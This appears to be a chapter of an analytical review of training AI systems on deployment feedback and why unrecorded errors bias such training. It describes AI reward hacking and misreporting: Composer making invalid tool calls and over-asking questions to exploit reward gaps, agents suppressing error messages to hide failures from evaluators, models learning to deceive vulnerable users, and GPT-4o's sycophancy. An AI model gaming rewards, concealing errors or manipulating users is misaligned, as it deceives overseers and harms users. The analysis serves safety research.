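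The person who discovers a failure may not be a user. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 695 reported incidents involving AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. In one, Amazon's Kiro agent was supposed to fix a bug and instead took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. The people who lost the service had never used the agent, so they had no conversation with it in which to complain.

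### Defects found after the code is merged

Software is a good place to look for late failures because its public records show later changes. Programmers propose a change in a *pull request*, and *merging* it means accepting it into the project. A merged change may still contain a defect, so a developer of coding agents who counts every merge as a success may miss failures.

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 4,505 merged pull requests by AI agents for 30 days each. They looked for later fixes to the same files, then used human reviewers and an AI judge to check whether each fix corrected the original change. They found that 4.5% of the pull requests had a fix that did. In the same projects over the same period, the odds of such a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). A training system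 that rewarded every merge would also have rewarded the changes that later needed fixing.

Half of the fixes recorded in the 30 days arrived within the first week. If the delays followed the exponential distribution in Chapelle's advertising model, the average wait would be about 11 days, and 93% of all fixes would arrive by day 30. But a study that stops at 30 days can't show whether a second group of defects takes much longer to surface.

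Some errors in AI-written code last for weeks. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) tracked the problems that automatic code checkers found in 302,600 AI-written changes. In one project, the agent Devin used a variable it had never defined, which would crash the program whenever that part ran. The maintainer fixed it after 42 days. In another, GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant, and the bug lasted more than three weeks.

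Of the tracked problems, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. The share was 22.8% for problems more than nine months old and 21.3% for those less than three months old. This suggests that programmers fix most problems fairly soon and leave the rest, although the groups come from different periods and projects. Many of the remaining problems may do little harm, since 89% of all the problems were "code smells", untidy patterns that make a program harder to maintain. The problems were also detectable early. A checker could have flagged the undefined variable before anyone merged it, but it was found late because nobody looked.

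Code survival is an appealing training signal because software can measure it automatically. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines of merged code and found that AI-written lines were not modified sooner than human-written ones. When each pull request was given equal weight, AI-written lines lasted longer. But programmers change good code to add features, and they leave defective code alone until someone discovers the defect. The study therefore treats an unmodified line as censored, meaning that what will eventually happen to it is unknown. A developer who rewarded survival would again be treating the lack of a reported problem as success.

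The comparison with human code also depends heavily on method. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), the same researchers ran 88 versions of the analysis. For code from supervised assistants, mostly Copilot, the direction of the result was nearly always the same. For Devin, the answer changed with how they calculated uncertainty. Xia and Miller had earlier found that AI-written code needed bug fixes at 1.49 times the human rate. The 2026 study repeated that design on its own data, and the result depended on how the researchers decided which changes were bug fixes.

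Several other 2026 studies found that AI-written code had no more defects than human code, or had fewer. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bug fixes back to the changes that introduced the bugs, and found a lower share of such changes in agents' pull requests than in people's. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company where programmers followed their AI-written pull requests with a bug fix within a week 5.3 percentage points more often. They also added a new feature afterward 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been busier in general.

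*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) covered far more projects. It checked whether the last change before a human bug fix was AI-written, and found that this happened 0.33 to 0.56 times as often as the AI's share of all changes would predict. But it counted only human fixes. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that when agents' merged changes were fixed, the agent that wrote the change made 69.6% of the fixes and people made 27.4%. The two studies cover mostly different agents, but if agents generally repair their own mistakes, a count of human fixes would miss most of those mistakes.

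All of these studies count only defects that someone has found, so they measure the defect rate multiplied by the chance of discovery. AI-written code will look worse than it is if people examine it more closely than their own, and better than it is if they rarely look at it again. The evidence shows that a merge comes too early to be treated as the final outcome, but it does not settle whether AI-written or human-written code has more defects.

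### Who bothers to rate

Only 1–3% of users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, according to a figure cited in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026). If unhappy users are more likely to leave ratings, the ratings will make the assistant look worse than it is.

Suppose an assistant handles 10,000 conversations and fails in 10% of them. Users rate 5% of the failures and 1% of the successes, and every rating is accurate. The developer receives 50 thumbs-down from the 1,000 failures and 90 thumbs-up from the 9,000 successes.

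| Method | Calculation | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Use ratings alone | 90 / 140 | 64% |
| Count silence as success | 9,950 / 10,000 | 99.5% |
| Know every outcome | 9,000 / 10,000 | 90% |

Ratings can therefore understate quality even though 95% of failures go unreported, because happy users are even less likely than unhappy ones to leave a rating. Counting silence as success overstates quality, since most unhappy users also say nothing.

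The developer can't work out the truth from the ratings, since very different assistants could produce the same 50 thumbs-down and 90 thumbs-up:

| True success rate | Share of failures rated | Share of successes rated |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 0.95% |
| 90% | 5% | 1% |
| 64% | 1.4% | 1.4% |

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) describes the problem as two equations with three unknowns: the success rate, the chance that a happy user leaves a rating, and the chance that an unhappy user does.

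Morandi and Viswanathan's May 2026 paper cites a deployed system that appeared to satisfy users 34% of the time when its true rate was 83%. Unhappy users would have to be about 9.5 times as likely to rate as happy ones to produce that gap. The figures come from *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (Gupta and Morandi, 2025), a defensive publication, which companies use to stop others from patenting an idea. The two papers share an author, and the earlier paper's abstract gives neither figure. Morandi and Viswanathan also call the 83% "recovered", which suggests that it came from a statistical correction rather than from checking the answers. This example is a poor basis for estimating the size of the bias in other systems.

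Their own experiment uses simulated users to rate AI answers from a public dataset, and treats GPT-4's scores as the truth. The simulated users rated bad answers more often than good ones. Across the bias strengths they tested, the average rating differed from the true success rate by 25 to 43 percentage points. Adding rough assumptions about how often happy and unhappy users give ratings reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points.

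Those assumptions are hard to find for a real system. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest deriving them from the numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down, using a provisional success rate of 50%. In the example of 10,000 conversations, this would imply that 1.8% of happy users and 1% of unhappy ones give ratings. The developer would conclude that unhappy users are less likely to rate, when they are five times as likely. The method is reasonable for a system that succeeds about half the time, but it would badly mislead the developer of a good one. Independently checking the outcomes of a sample of conversations would avoid having to guess the success rate.

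Even a perfect correction would recover only what users think of the answers. A user caught in the confidence trap would give a wrong answer a thumbs-up, and the corrected data would still count it as a success.

### Copying as a sign of approval

Developers can also use *implicit feedback*, such as whether someone copied an answer, which requires no effort from users. The company behind the code editor Cursor already trains on rewards from users' behaviour. Copying an answer usually means that the user liked it, but not copying it is ambiguous, because people often copy a useful fact or piece of code but seldom copy a friendly conversation, even one they enjoy.

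Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe a correction for this. They write

Y = Y* × T,

where Y is 1 if the user copied the answer, Y* is 1 if the user liked it, and T is 1 if this is a situation in which the user would copy an answer they liked. An uncopied answer can therefore belong to one of three groups: liked by someone who wasn't going to copy it, disliked by someone who would have copied a good answer, or disliked by someone who wasn't going to copy anything.

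Suppose users like 80% of a model's answers, both to factual questions and in casual chat. They never copy answers they dislike, and they copy 95% of the factual answers they like but only 5% of the chat answers they like. Of all factual answers, 24% go uncopied (20% that users disliked and 4% that they liked), so an uncopied one has a 17% chance of being one they liked. Of all chat answers, 96% go uncopied (20% disliked and 76% liked), so the chance is 79%. If the developer labelled every uncopied answer as bad, the model would learn to avoid casual chat.

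The method trains one model to estimate the chance that the user liked an answer and another to estimate the chance that the user was inclined to copy it. For each uncopied answer, it uses both estimates to calculate the probability that the answer belongs to each group. It then retrains the models with those probabilities as weights, and repeats. An uncopied chat answer would count mostly as a good example, and an uncopied factual answer mostly as a bad one.

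Wang and colleagues prove that this gives an unbiased training target if the estimated group probabilities are correct. That condition is hard to meet because the log contains only the product of the two chances, just as the hospital's records contain only the product of error rate and capture probability. The method worked well in experiments, but these used datasets of explicit ratings with simulated copying, so they don't show how well it would separate liking from copying habits in a real product.

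Users also copy answers before trying them, so the user in the earlier example who copied a faulty formula into a spreadsheet would count as satisfied. The correction adjusts for good answers that nobody copied, but it can't identify bad answers that users copied because they thought they were correct.

Other signals depend less on a single action. Chang and colleagues recorded paid participants' mouse movements and gaze as they compared answers from two AI models. A model that used only the text predicted which answer a participant preferred 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Adding mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%. That gain is useful across many conversations, but more than a third of the predictions would still be wrong.

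### Learning from the next message

Users sometimes indicate a failure in their next message, for example by correcting a date or rewording a request. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that more than half of users' later messages in long conversations contained some feedback, most of it negative. But when they tested an AI model on fully labelled conversations, it detected only 36% of the feedback messages.

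Praise could be misleading too. In one of the two datasets, users often praised the assistant for complying with a harmful request that it should have refused. A developer who treated praise as a reward would train the assistant to comply with such requests more often.

Liu and colleagues used complaints to write better answers, then trained a model on those answers. This helped on MTBench, a set of short questions, but not on WildBench, which has longer and more complex ones. They concluded that user feedback is a noisy training signal.

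Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argued in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026) that the fault lay in how researchers had evaluated the feedback. They had two models revise answers that real users had complained about, both with and without seeing the complaint. Seeing the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller. They then asked an AI judge, which did not see the complaint, to choose between the two revisions in cases where only the one based on the complaint had fixed the problem. The judge chose the fixed answer in only 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

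If AI judges often prefer the unfixed answer, benchmarks that rely on them, such as MTBench and WildBench, could miss a real improvement. But an AI model also decided which revisions counted as fixed, and on the real complaints its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24). It may sometimes have credited a revision for following the complaint when the answer was no better.

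A second experiment, in which the researchers planted the errors, gives firmer evidence. The human check agreed well with the AI verdicts (kappa 0.81). Feedback raised the larger model's success from 86.3% to 95.6% and the smaller one's from 42.7% to 77.9%. The AI judge chose the properly fixed answer 54.6% of the time for the larger model and 80.9% for the smaller. Complaints therefore contain information that the models lack, and AI judges can overlook its value. This doesn't refute the 2025 result, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether a complaint helps repair one answer and did not train a model on many complaints.

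The planted errors also show a weakness in using AI models to label silent conversations. The larger model picked the smaller model's correct revision 87.7% of the time on problems it could fix without feedback, but 72.2% of the time on problems it could fix only with feedback. A developer who used the same model to answer users and to look for unreported failures would be most likely to miss the errors that the model could not have corrected on its own.

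## Reinforcement learning on rewards recorded in deployment

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor retrains Composer, the coding model in its editor, on users' reactions. The editor records what people do after Composer suggests a change. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of words and code) from these interactions, turns the users' responses into rewards, and trains the model on them. It then tests the new version and releases it if the tests show no serious decline. The cycle takes about five hours and runs several times a day.

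Coding models usually learn in simulated environments, which reproduce a computer well but its user poorly. Training on real use removes the need to simulate the user. Because the cycle is short, the training data also come from the version being trained, or one very close to it. Cursor says that training on older data is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor A/B tested the method on Composer 1.5, giving different versions to different users. The share of edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Cursor published no sample sizes or margins of error with these figures. The first two measures depend on what users noticed, so an edit with a hidden bug could count as a success on both.

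### Other systems that learn from their users

Meta tested users' reactions as rewards but decided not to train on them directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the models behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta wanted to increase engagement, meaning how many people chat with the characters and how much. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement in week-long A/B tests.

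The researchers found several problems with the reactions. Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but gave one to the concrete answer that followed, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up scored long answers higher than clarifying questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so the signal rewarded it. The share of positive reactions varied so much by topic, for example between romantic role-play and image requests, that a reward model could score the topic instead of the answer.

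Another signal was whether the user replied within ten minutes. This counts silence as failure, the opposite of the hospital's rule, and would penalize an answer that gave the user what they wanted. Meta ended up using trained annotators' preferences as the main reward, and used user signals only to help choose answers for a training set.

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) scores each step an agent takes by what comes next, such as the user's reply or a program's output. An AI judge gives the step +1, 0 or −1, and is instructed to treat it as good if the user moves on or a tool returns a result without an error. A command that deleted the wrong file without an error message would therefore score +1. Nothing follows the last answer in a session, so the judge has nothing to score it by.

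With this method, a model adapted to three simulated users in about ten sessions on average. But these users wanted things anyone could see in the answer, such as a friendly tone or no bold text, so the experiment doesn't show how the method handles errors that users can't see.

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) train a model on users' replies without turning them into scores. They compare the probability the model assigns to each token of its answer before and after it reads the reply, and train it to avoid tokens that become less probable. Training on real conversations raised one model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, from 49.3 to 51.9. The researchers started with about 20,000 conversations and dropped about 6,000 in which the user never replied. In the larger collection that Potts and Sudhof studied,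 the same filter would have removed 63% of conversations.

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026), from Tencent, trains a code-completion model on the code that programmers eventually leave in place of its suggestions. This gives the model a corrected answer, which is more informative than a score. The share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. But the software stops tracking edits when the programmer switches files or changes the surrounding code, and it treats the code at that moment as correct. If the programmer finds a bug in that code a week later, it is already in the training data as the right answer.

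### How training can favour unrecorded errors

The hospital's model predicted risks, and the capture probability depended on the patient. In reinforcement learning, the model chooses actions that can affect both the chance of an error and the chance that anyone records it.

Training can favour actions whose errors go unrecorded, even when those actions cause more errors, if three things are true: training makes actions with a higher recorded reward more likely, some errors never reduce the recorded reward, and the chance that an error is recorded depends on what the model does.

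Suppose a coding agent can fix a bug with either a plain fix, which produces an obvious error message if it is wrong, or a quiet fix, which also suppresses error messages. Each fix earns one point unless someone records an error, in which case it earns nothing. If a fix is wrong with probability p, and someone records the error with probability c when it is wrong, the average recorded reward is 1 − pc.

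| | Plain fix | Quiet fix |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, p | 5% | 8% |
| Capture probability, c | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Errors per 1,000 fixes | 50 | 80 |
| Recorded errors per 1,000 fixes | 45 | 32 |
| Average recorded reward | 0.955 | 0.968 |
| Average reward if every error counted | 0.950 | 0.920 |

If the model chooses the quiet fix with probability π, a standard training step changes the log-odds of that choice in proportion to π(1 − π) times the difference in average reward between the quiet and plain fixes. The true difference is −0.030, which would make the quiet fix less likely, but training uses the recorded difference of +0.013 and so makes it more likely. If the model went from always making plain fixes to always making quiet ones, recorded errors would fall by 29% while actual errors rose by 60%.

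As with the ranking of patients, the order reverses because c falls by a larger factor (2.25) than p rises (1.6). If the developer captured more than 56% of the quiet fix's errors, training would favour the plain fix.

All of this can happen without the model intending anything, or knowing that errors go unrecorded or that records exist. The same calculation would apply to a table with two entries if software raised the number beside whichever entry had scored better.

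If c is the same for every action, the ranking of actions doesn't change, but the learning signal is weaker. If c were 0.4 for both fixes, the rewards would be 0.980 and 0.968, a gap of 0.012 instead of 0.030. When errors are rare, the developer would need about 2.5 times as many cases to detect that gap with the same confidence.

But a constant c can still change the model's choice if the reward includes something besides errors. Suppose the plain fix loses 0.020 points for taking longer but gains 0.030 from its lower error rate, so it is the better choice. If c is 0.4, the recorded reward includes only 0.012 of that gain, which is less than the penalty for slowness, so training favours the quiet fix.

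### Testing the premises on real systems

Training generally raises the reward it targets, but not smoothly. Jackson and colleagues call their reward noisy and say that progress takes large batches of data. Training can also raise a score without improving what the score is supposed to predict. For Meta's twelfth version, a reward model preferred the new answers to the previous version's 70.7% of the time on user traffic, but engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning. Many training methods penalise a model for moving too far from an earlier version, which limits the size of a harmful change but does not reverse it.

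The studies of hospitals and AI assistants leave little doubt that some errors go unrecorded. The argument also assumes that the model's own behaviour affects which errors go unrecorded. This is less certain, but Composer provides two examples.

Composer reads files and runs commands by making tool calls, which are instructions in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never led to a negative reward.

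A simple case shows why discarding these examples encouraged them. Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and failure −1, and the model succeeds at a hard task 30% of the time. A proper attempt then earns −0.4 on average, so training makes proper attempts less likely. The probabilities of the model's options must add up to 1, so the other options, including the broken call, become more likely. Discarding a broken call therefore acts like giving it a reward of zero, which is better than −0.4. On an easy task with a 90% success rate, a proper attempt earns 0.8 on average, so training makes the broken call less likely.

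Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward kept favouring them, and the share of responses with edits dropped sharply. Meta had found that thumbs-up ratings had the opposite effect and discouraged clarifying questions. Training on users' reactions can therefore make a model either too cautious or too bold.

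Cursor fixed both problems by counting broken calls as failures and changing the part of the reward that favoured questions. Both are strong examples of a model learning to exploit a gap in the record, but Cursor had created the gaps itself and had the data to find them. For instance, it noticed the problem with questions because it was monitoring how often Composer edited code. No comparable monitoring exists for a bug that a customer discovers a month later. Most of the evidence on errors discovered elsewhere comes from simulations.

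### What users, other rewards and tests can catch

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing what its developer wanted, is a bigger risk when training on real use. But they argue that it is also more likely to be caught. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users trying to get work done are "less forgiving", so each attempted hack serves as a bug report.

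This is a good argument for failures that users notice, such as code that won't run, but it is weaker for errors discovered late. Cursor says that Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed agent-written pull requests. If the delays before fixes were exponentially distributed, the average wait was about 11 days, and only about 2% of the fixes would arrive within five hours.

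Programmers catch many other errors before they merge a change, so c would be much higher than 2% for coding errors as a whole. But for the errors they miss, c would be very low when Cursor computes the reward, no matter how angry the user is later. Cursor could have replaced the model about 50 times before an average fix arrived.

Another reply is that developers can also use rewards that don't depend on user complaints, such as automatic tests, code checkers and expert ratings. Suppose a code checker finds 30% of the unreported errors in plain fixes and the same share in quiet ones. The developer would then record 46.5 errors per 1,000 plain fixes and 46.4 per 1,000 quiet ones. If the checker found more than 30% of the unreported errors in each, training would favour the plain fix.

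An imperfect extra reward can therefore help, but only if it detects the error at the time. A checker can detect an undefined variable, but checking the man's notes in January would not have revealed an abscess that nobody had scanned for. Further training would also favour any errors that both the users and the checker miss.

Tests before release have a similar limit. They use tasks with known answers, so they can reveal errors that no user has reported, but only the kinds someone thought to include. They can also miss gradual changes. With 1,000 tasks and an error rate near 5%, a comparison of two versions has a margin of error of about two percentage points. If each update raised the error rate by 0.1 points, comparing each version with the last would show nothing unusual. After 20 updates, about four days at Cursor's fastest pace, the rate would have risen by two points. Comparing each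 new version with a fixed older one would make this drift easier to detect.

Cursor expects agents to work for longer before they return to the user. Feedback would then be less frequent but clearer, because the user would be judging a finished piece of work. That should expose errors that are invisible in a single edit, but it would not help with errors that appear after the user has accepted the work.

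### Ratings given before the consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when people rate advice before they see its results. They trained AI shopping assistants to advise simulated customers, played by a larger language model. Each customer could buy one of three products or nothing. The assistant knew every product's features, but the customer had to ask about them.

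The researchers measured the customers' satisfaction and, separately, how well their purchases turned out. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that did not meet the customer's requirement scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $800 when the cheapest suitable product cost $600 would score 0.75.

When assistants learned from ratings given right after the conversation, satisfaction rose throughout training while the true score fell below zero, meaning that customers would on average have done better to buy nothing. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the assistant said that two of the three televisions had it, though none did.

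The alternative is *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS). Software simulates the purchase and its result, and the customer gives a rating only after learning the outcome. Assistants trained this way ended with a positive true score, and satisfaction also rose. In the television example, the assistant admitted that no product had 8K resolution. Results were similar for restaurant recommendations and advice on courses. In an online study with real people, hindsight training also improved their results and satisfaction.

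The simulated outcomes don't have to be fully accurate for the method to help. The assistant's claims don't influence them, so it can't raise its reward by making the customer too optimistic. But the simulation can only include consequences it has some way to predict. The simulated shop had a table of every product's true features. For the man with back pain, simulated hindsight can remove a reason to mislead him, but a simulator with only the doctor's notes would have no new information about his spine and would almost always predict that he had no abscess.

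An agent can also hide an error that has already happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) analyses evaluators who see only part of an agent's behaviour. In one example, an agent installs software and a person judges its work from the log. The agent can discard a command's error messages, so the command may have failed even if the log shows no errors.

Suppose a visible error costs one point, and an evaluator who sees an empty log thinks there is a 30% chance that it hides an error. The expected penalty for a hidden error is 0.3 points, so training favours hiding it. The evaluator could remove this advantage by treating every empty log as a failure, but that would punish agents whose work produced no errors. In terms of the earlier argument, the agent controls c directly. The analysis is theoretical. Liang and colleagues cite it to warn that feedback from users who can't fully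 observe an assistant could teach it to deceive.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users in settings based on practical uses of AI. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

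Such behaviour would be easy to miss. A random sample of 100 conversations would include two with vulnerable users on average, and 13% of such samples would include none. The behaviour would also barely change the average rating across all users. The result also means a model can learn a different policy for each type of user, so a high overall capture probability does not protect the people who are least likely to notice a problem. The experiment shows that training can produce this behaviour, but because the users were simulated, it does not show how often this would happen with real ones.

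### Learning from polite customers

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, November 2026) studies what happens when a small model keeps learning from its users for weeks or months. Each simulated day, the model attempted 30 tasks, and each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes. This method is simpler than the reinforcement learning at Cursor, but it also makes accepted behaviour more likely. The study covers 127 runs, some lasting a simulated year.

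In a simulated online shop, models that learned from true outcomes improved from 13 to about 62 points out of 100 within a week and stayed there. Other runs used a separate AI judge that saw only the request and the user's reaction. When the simulated users became more realistic, and therefore more polite, three of five such runs fell to between 0 and 3 points after the first night. In each of the three, the judge had counted one to three failures as successes because the user had thanked the model for trying and then left.

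Kongsilp then built a stricter judge, which first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. Four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, but by day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22. At most 10% of their training examples were failures. They had about two examples a day, compared with about 20 for the models that learned from true outcomes. The study did not establish whether this scarcity caused the decline.

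The other simulation was a customer-service desk where customers couldn't see the company's database, so a customer who asked to cancel a flight couldn't tell whether the agent had cancelled it. The judge usually interpreted the customers' thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. Over 30 days, the larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4%.

Models trained on true outcomes also declined, from 23% to 13%. With three runs of each kind, the gap between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The difference was clearer on the airline tasks, where models trained on customers' reactions fell from 25% to 2%, while all three trained on true outcomes ended at 35%.

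Both models were very small and failed most tasks from the start, so most of the thanks they received probably followed failures. A better model would have fewer failures to learn from, but that would not always solve the problem. Before training, the judge accepted 50% of successful retail conversations and 6% of failed ones. For airline conversations, it accepted 6% of successes and 30% of failures. One possible reason is that some airline requests should be refused, and customers may be less grateful for a refusal.

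If a model succeeded 90% of the time and customers reacted in the same way, about 1% of the accepted retail conversations would be failures, compared with 36% of the accepted airline conversations. These figures are rough because they come from a small number of conversations, but they suggest that users' thanks are most misleading when a wrong answer pleases them more than the right one.

### Agents that face delayed consequences

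A capable agent might avoid errors whose effects appear later, even without a reward for it, if it could work out the consequences of its decisions. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) tested this by having 16 leading models run the buying desk of a simulated food wholesaler for 90 days. A restaurant that received too little could reduce its orders weeks later. When a shelf was empty, the sales records did not show what shoppers would have bought.

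Only three of the 16 models, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, earned more on average than a fixed buying rule. All 16 earned less than a program that followed an expert's methods. The researchers then examined nine models in 323 runs where customers reacted to shortages. In 21.4% of these runs, the agent wrote down that its own shortages had caused orders to fall. In only 3.7% of runs, it also protected all six customers against further shortages within three days.

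The figure is low partly because some agents had already acted. By day 14, for example, GPT-6 Astra was already protecting 93.5% of its customers' product orders, so it had little left to correct. But other agents clearly identified a problem and did too little about it. In 107 of the 136 cases where a model wrote down its own demand forecast, it stocked less than 60% of the forecast amount.

The researchers also trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B. In early experiments, they rewarded short-term success in restocking single items, which raised the daily scores but lowered profit over the 90 days. They then switched to a reward based on profit at the end of the quarter. The model started from a morning in the last month of a recorded run and earned 1 point if it finished with more profit than that run, and 0 otherwise.

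The profit calculation also subtracted an estimate of future sales lost to earlier shortages. Without that deduction, an agent could have improved its score by allowing shortages near the end of the quarter, because customers would reduce their orders only after the simulation had stopped.

On a business the model had not seen before, training reduced how often it withdrew protection from customers, from 5.8 to 1.0 times a quarter. One of 12 runs lost more than $10,000, compared with three of 12 before training. Average profit rose by $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so the increase could be due to chance. The model still lost an average of $4,495 a quarter, largely because it kept making expensive emergency purchases.

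Rewarding the later outcome therefore seems to have made the agent more consistent. Unlike a deployed system, however, the simulator could calculate the full cost of every decision, including the cost of orders that customers had not yet cut. A real wholesaler might never learn why it lost a customer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

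The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said that it had focused too much on "short-term feedback". A thumbs-up records what a user thinks of an answer at the time, so the rating would not change if the answer encouraged him to quit a job and he regretted it a month later.

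This only partly confirms the argument about unrecorded errors. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and called its explanation an early assessment. It did not measure how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings or how many users later regretted following the model's advice.

The episode is more informative about the safeguards. The main reward had apparently kept sycophancy in check until the other changes weakened its influence. Tests before release generally looked good, but none specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the new version's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users in a small A/B test had seemed to like it.

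OpenAI finished releasing the update to everyone on a Friday, and by Sunday user feedback and other monitoring had made the problem clear. It began a full rollback on Monday. This supports Cursor's view that real use can reveal what tests miss, at least when users can recognise the fault in the answers themselves. They would have had much more trouble recognising advice that sounded sensible but turned out badly months later.

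In May 2025, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to expert testers, and let some users try new versions early. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests looked good. It did not say it would stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it still described as often useful.

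By March 2026, Meta was keeping users' reactions out of its direct rewards, partly because thumbs-up ratings at the end of conversations had reproduced the sycophancy seen in ChatGPT, while Cursor was training directly on its users' behaviour and relying on tests and monitoring to catch problems. OpenAI's listed measures did not include asking users later how its advice had turned out.

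## Estimating and collecting the missing outcomes

A developer can estimate missing outcomes from the recorded ones or try to collect them. Estimating is cheaper, but it requires an assumption about the cases with no recorded outcome.

Suppose a hospital discharges 1,000 patients and learns that 30 of the discharges were errors and 500 patients stayed well, but hears nothing about the other 470. The error rate is 3% if all 470 are well and 50% if all 470 discharges were errors. The higher figure is implausible, but the records don't rule it out. Statisticians call the two figures *bounds*.

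More records of the same kind would not bring the bounds closer together. With 100,000 patients and the same proportions, they would still be 3% and 50%. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) demonstrated this with simulated data. As the number of records rose from 1,000 to 100,000, the calculated range for a model's risk, on a scale from 0 to 1, narrowed from a width of 0.614 to 0.147, but the part due to missing outcomes stayed at 0.095.

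### Weighting the known cases

*Inverse-probability weighting* counts each known case more heavily if it belongs to a kind the hospital often loses. The weight is 1 divided by the chance of knowing the outcome. Suppose half of the 1,000 patients live near the hospital and half live far away:

| | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Discharges | 500 | 500 |
| Known outcomes | 400 | 130 |
| Known errors | 20 | 10 |
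| Weight of each known case | 1.25 | 3.85 |
| Estimated errors | 25 | 38 |

The weighted estimate is 63 errors, or 6.3%. The unweighted error rate among known cases is 5.7%, which is too low because the model makes more errors on distant patients, and most of their outcomes are missing.

The method assumes that, among patients who live equally far away, the hospital is as likely to hear about an error as about a success. It fails if the error itself makes patients go elsewhere. If the hospital were half as likely to hear about an error as about a success in both groups, the true number of errors would be about 119, or 11.9%, but the first three rows of the table would be the same. Schubert and colleagues' ECG-only weights failed for a similar reason. They left out a warning sign that influenced whom doctors tested.

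*Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) tested weighting in five simulations of 10,000 patients each. The model's true AUC was 0.84. It appeared to be 0.68 when the simulation mostly revealed outcomes that were hard to predict, and 0.91 when it mostly revealed outcomes that were easy to predict. Weighting brought both figures back to 0.84.

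In another simulation, ill patients were twice as likely as healthy ones to have a known outcome. The AUC was unaffected, but the share of flagged patients who were ill appeared to be 86% instead of 75%. Weighting corrected this too, but only because the researchers knew the ratio of two to one, which a hospital can't learn from its own records.

Corbin and colleagues also studied models that advise doctors not to order blood tests with predictable results. If doctors follow the advice, the easy cases disappear from the data and the model seems to get worse. In simulations using Stanford patients' records, the apparent AUC fell by up to 20%, which could lead a hospital to scrap a model that was working well.

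The proposed solution is to withhold a random share of the alerts, such as 5%, so that doctors order those tests as usual. With a 5% share, each of these results gets a weight of 20. This recovered the true AUC in the simulations, and it doesn't require guessing doctors' reasons, because the software sets the chance of withholding an alert. The estimates become less precise as that chance gets smaller, since each result represents more missing ones.

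### Using differences and agreement between decision-makers

Weighting cannot account for a kind of case whose outcome is never known, because the formula would divide by zero. Some researchers therefore estimate these outcomes from the pattern of people's decisions.

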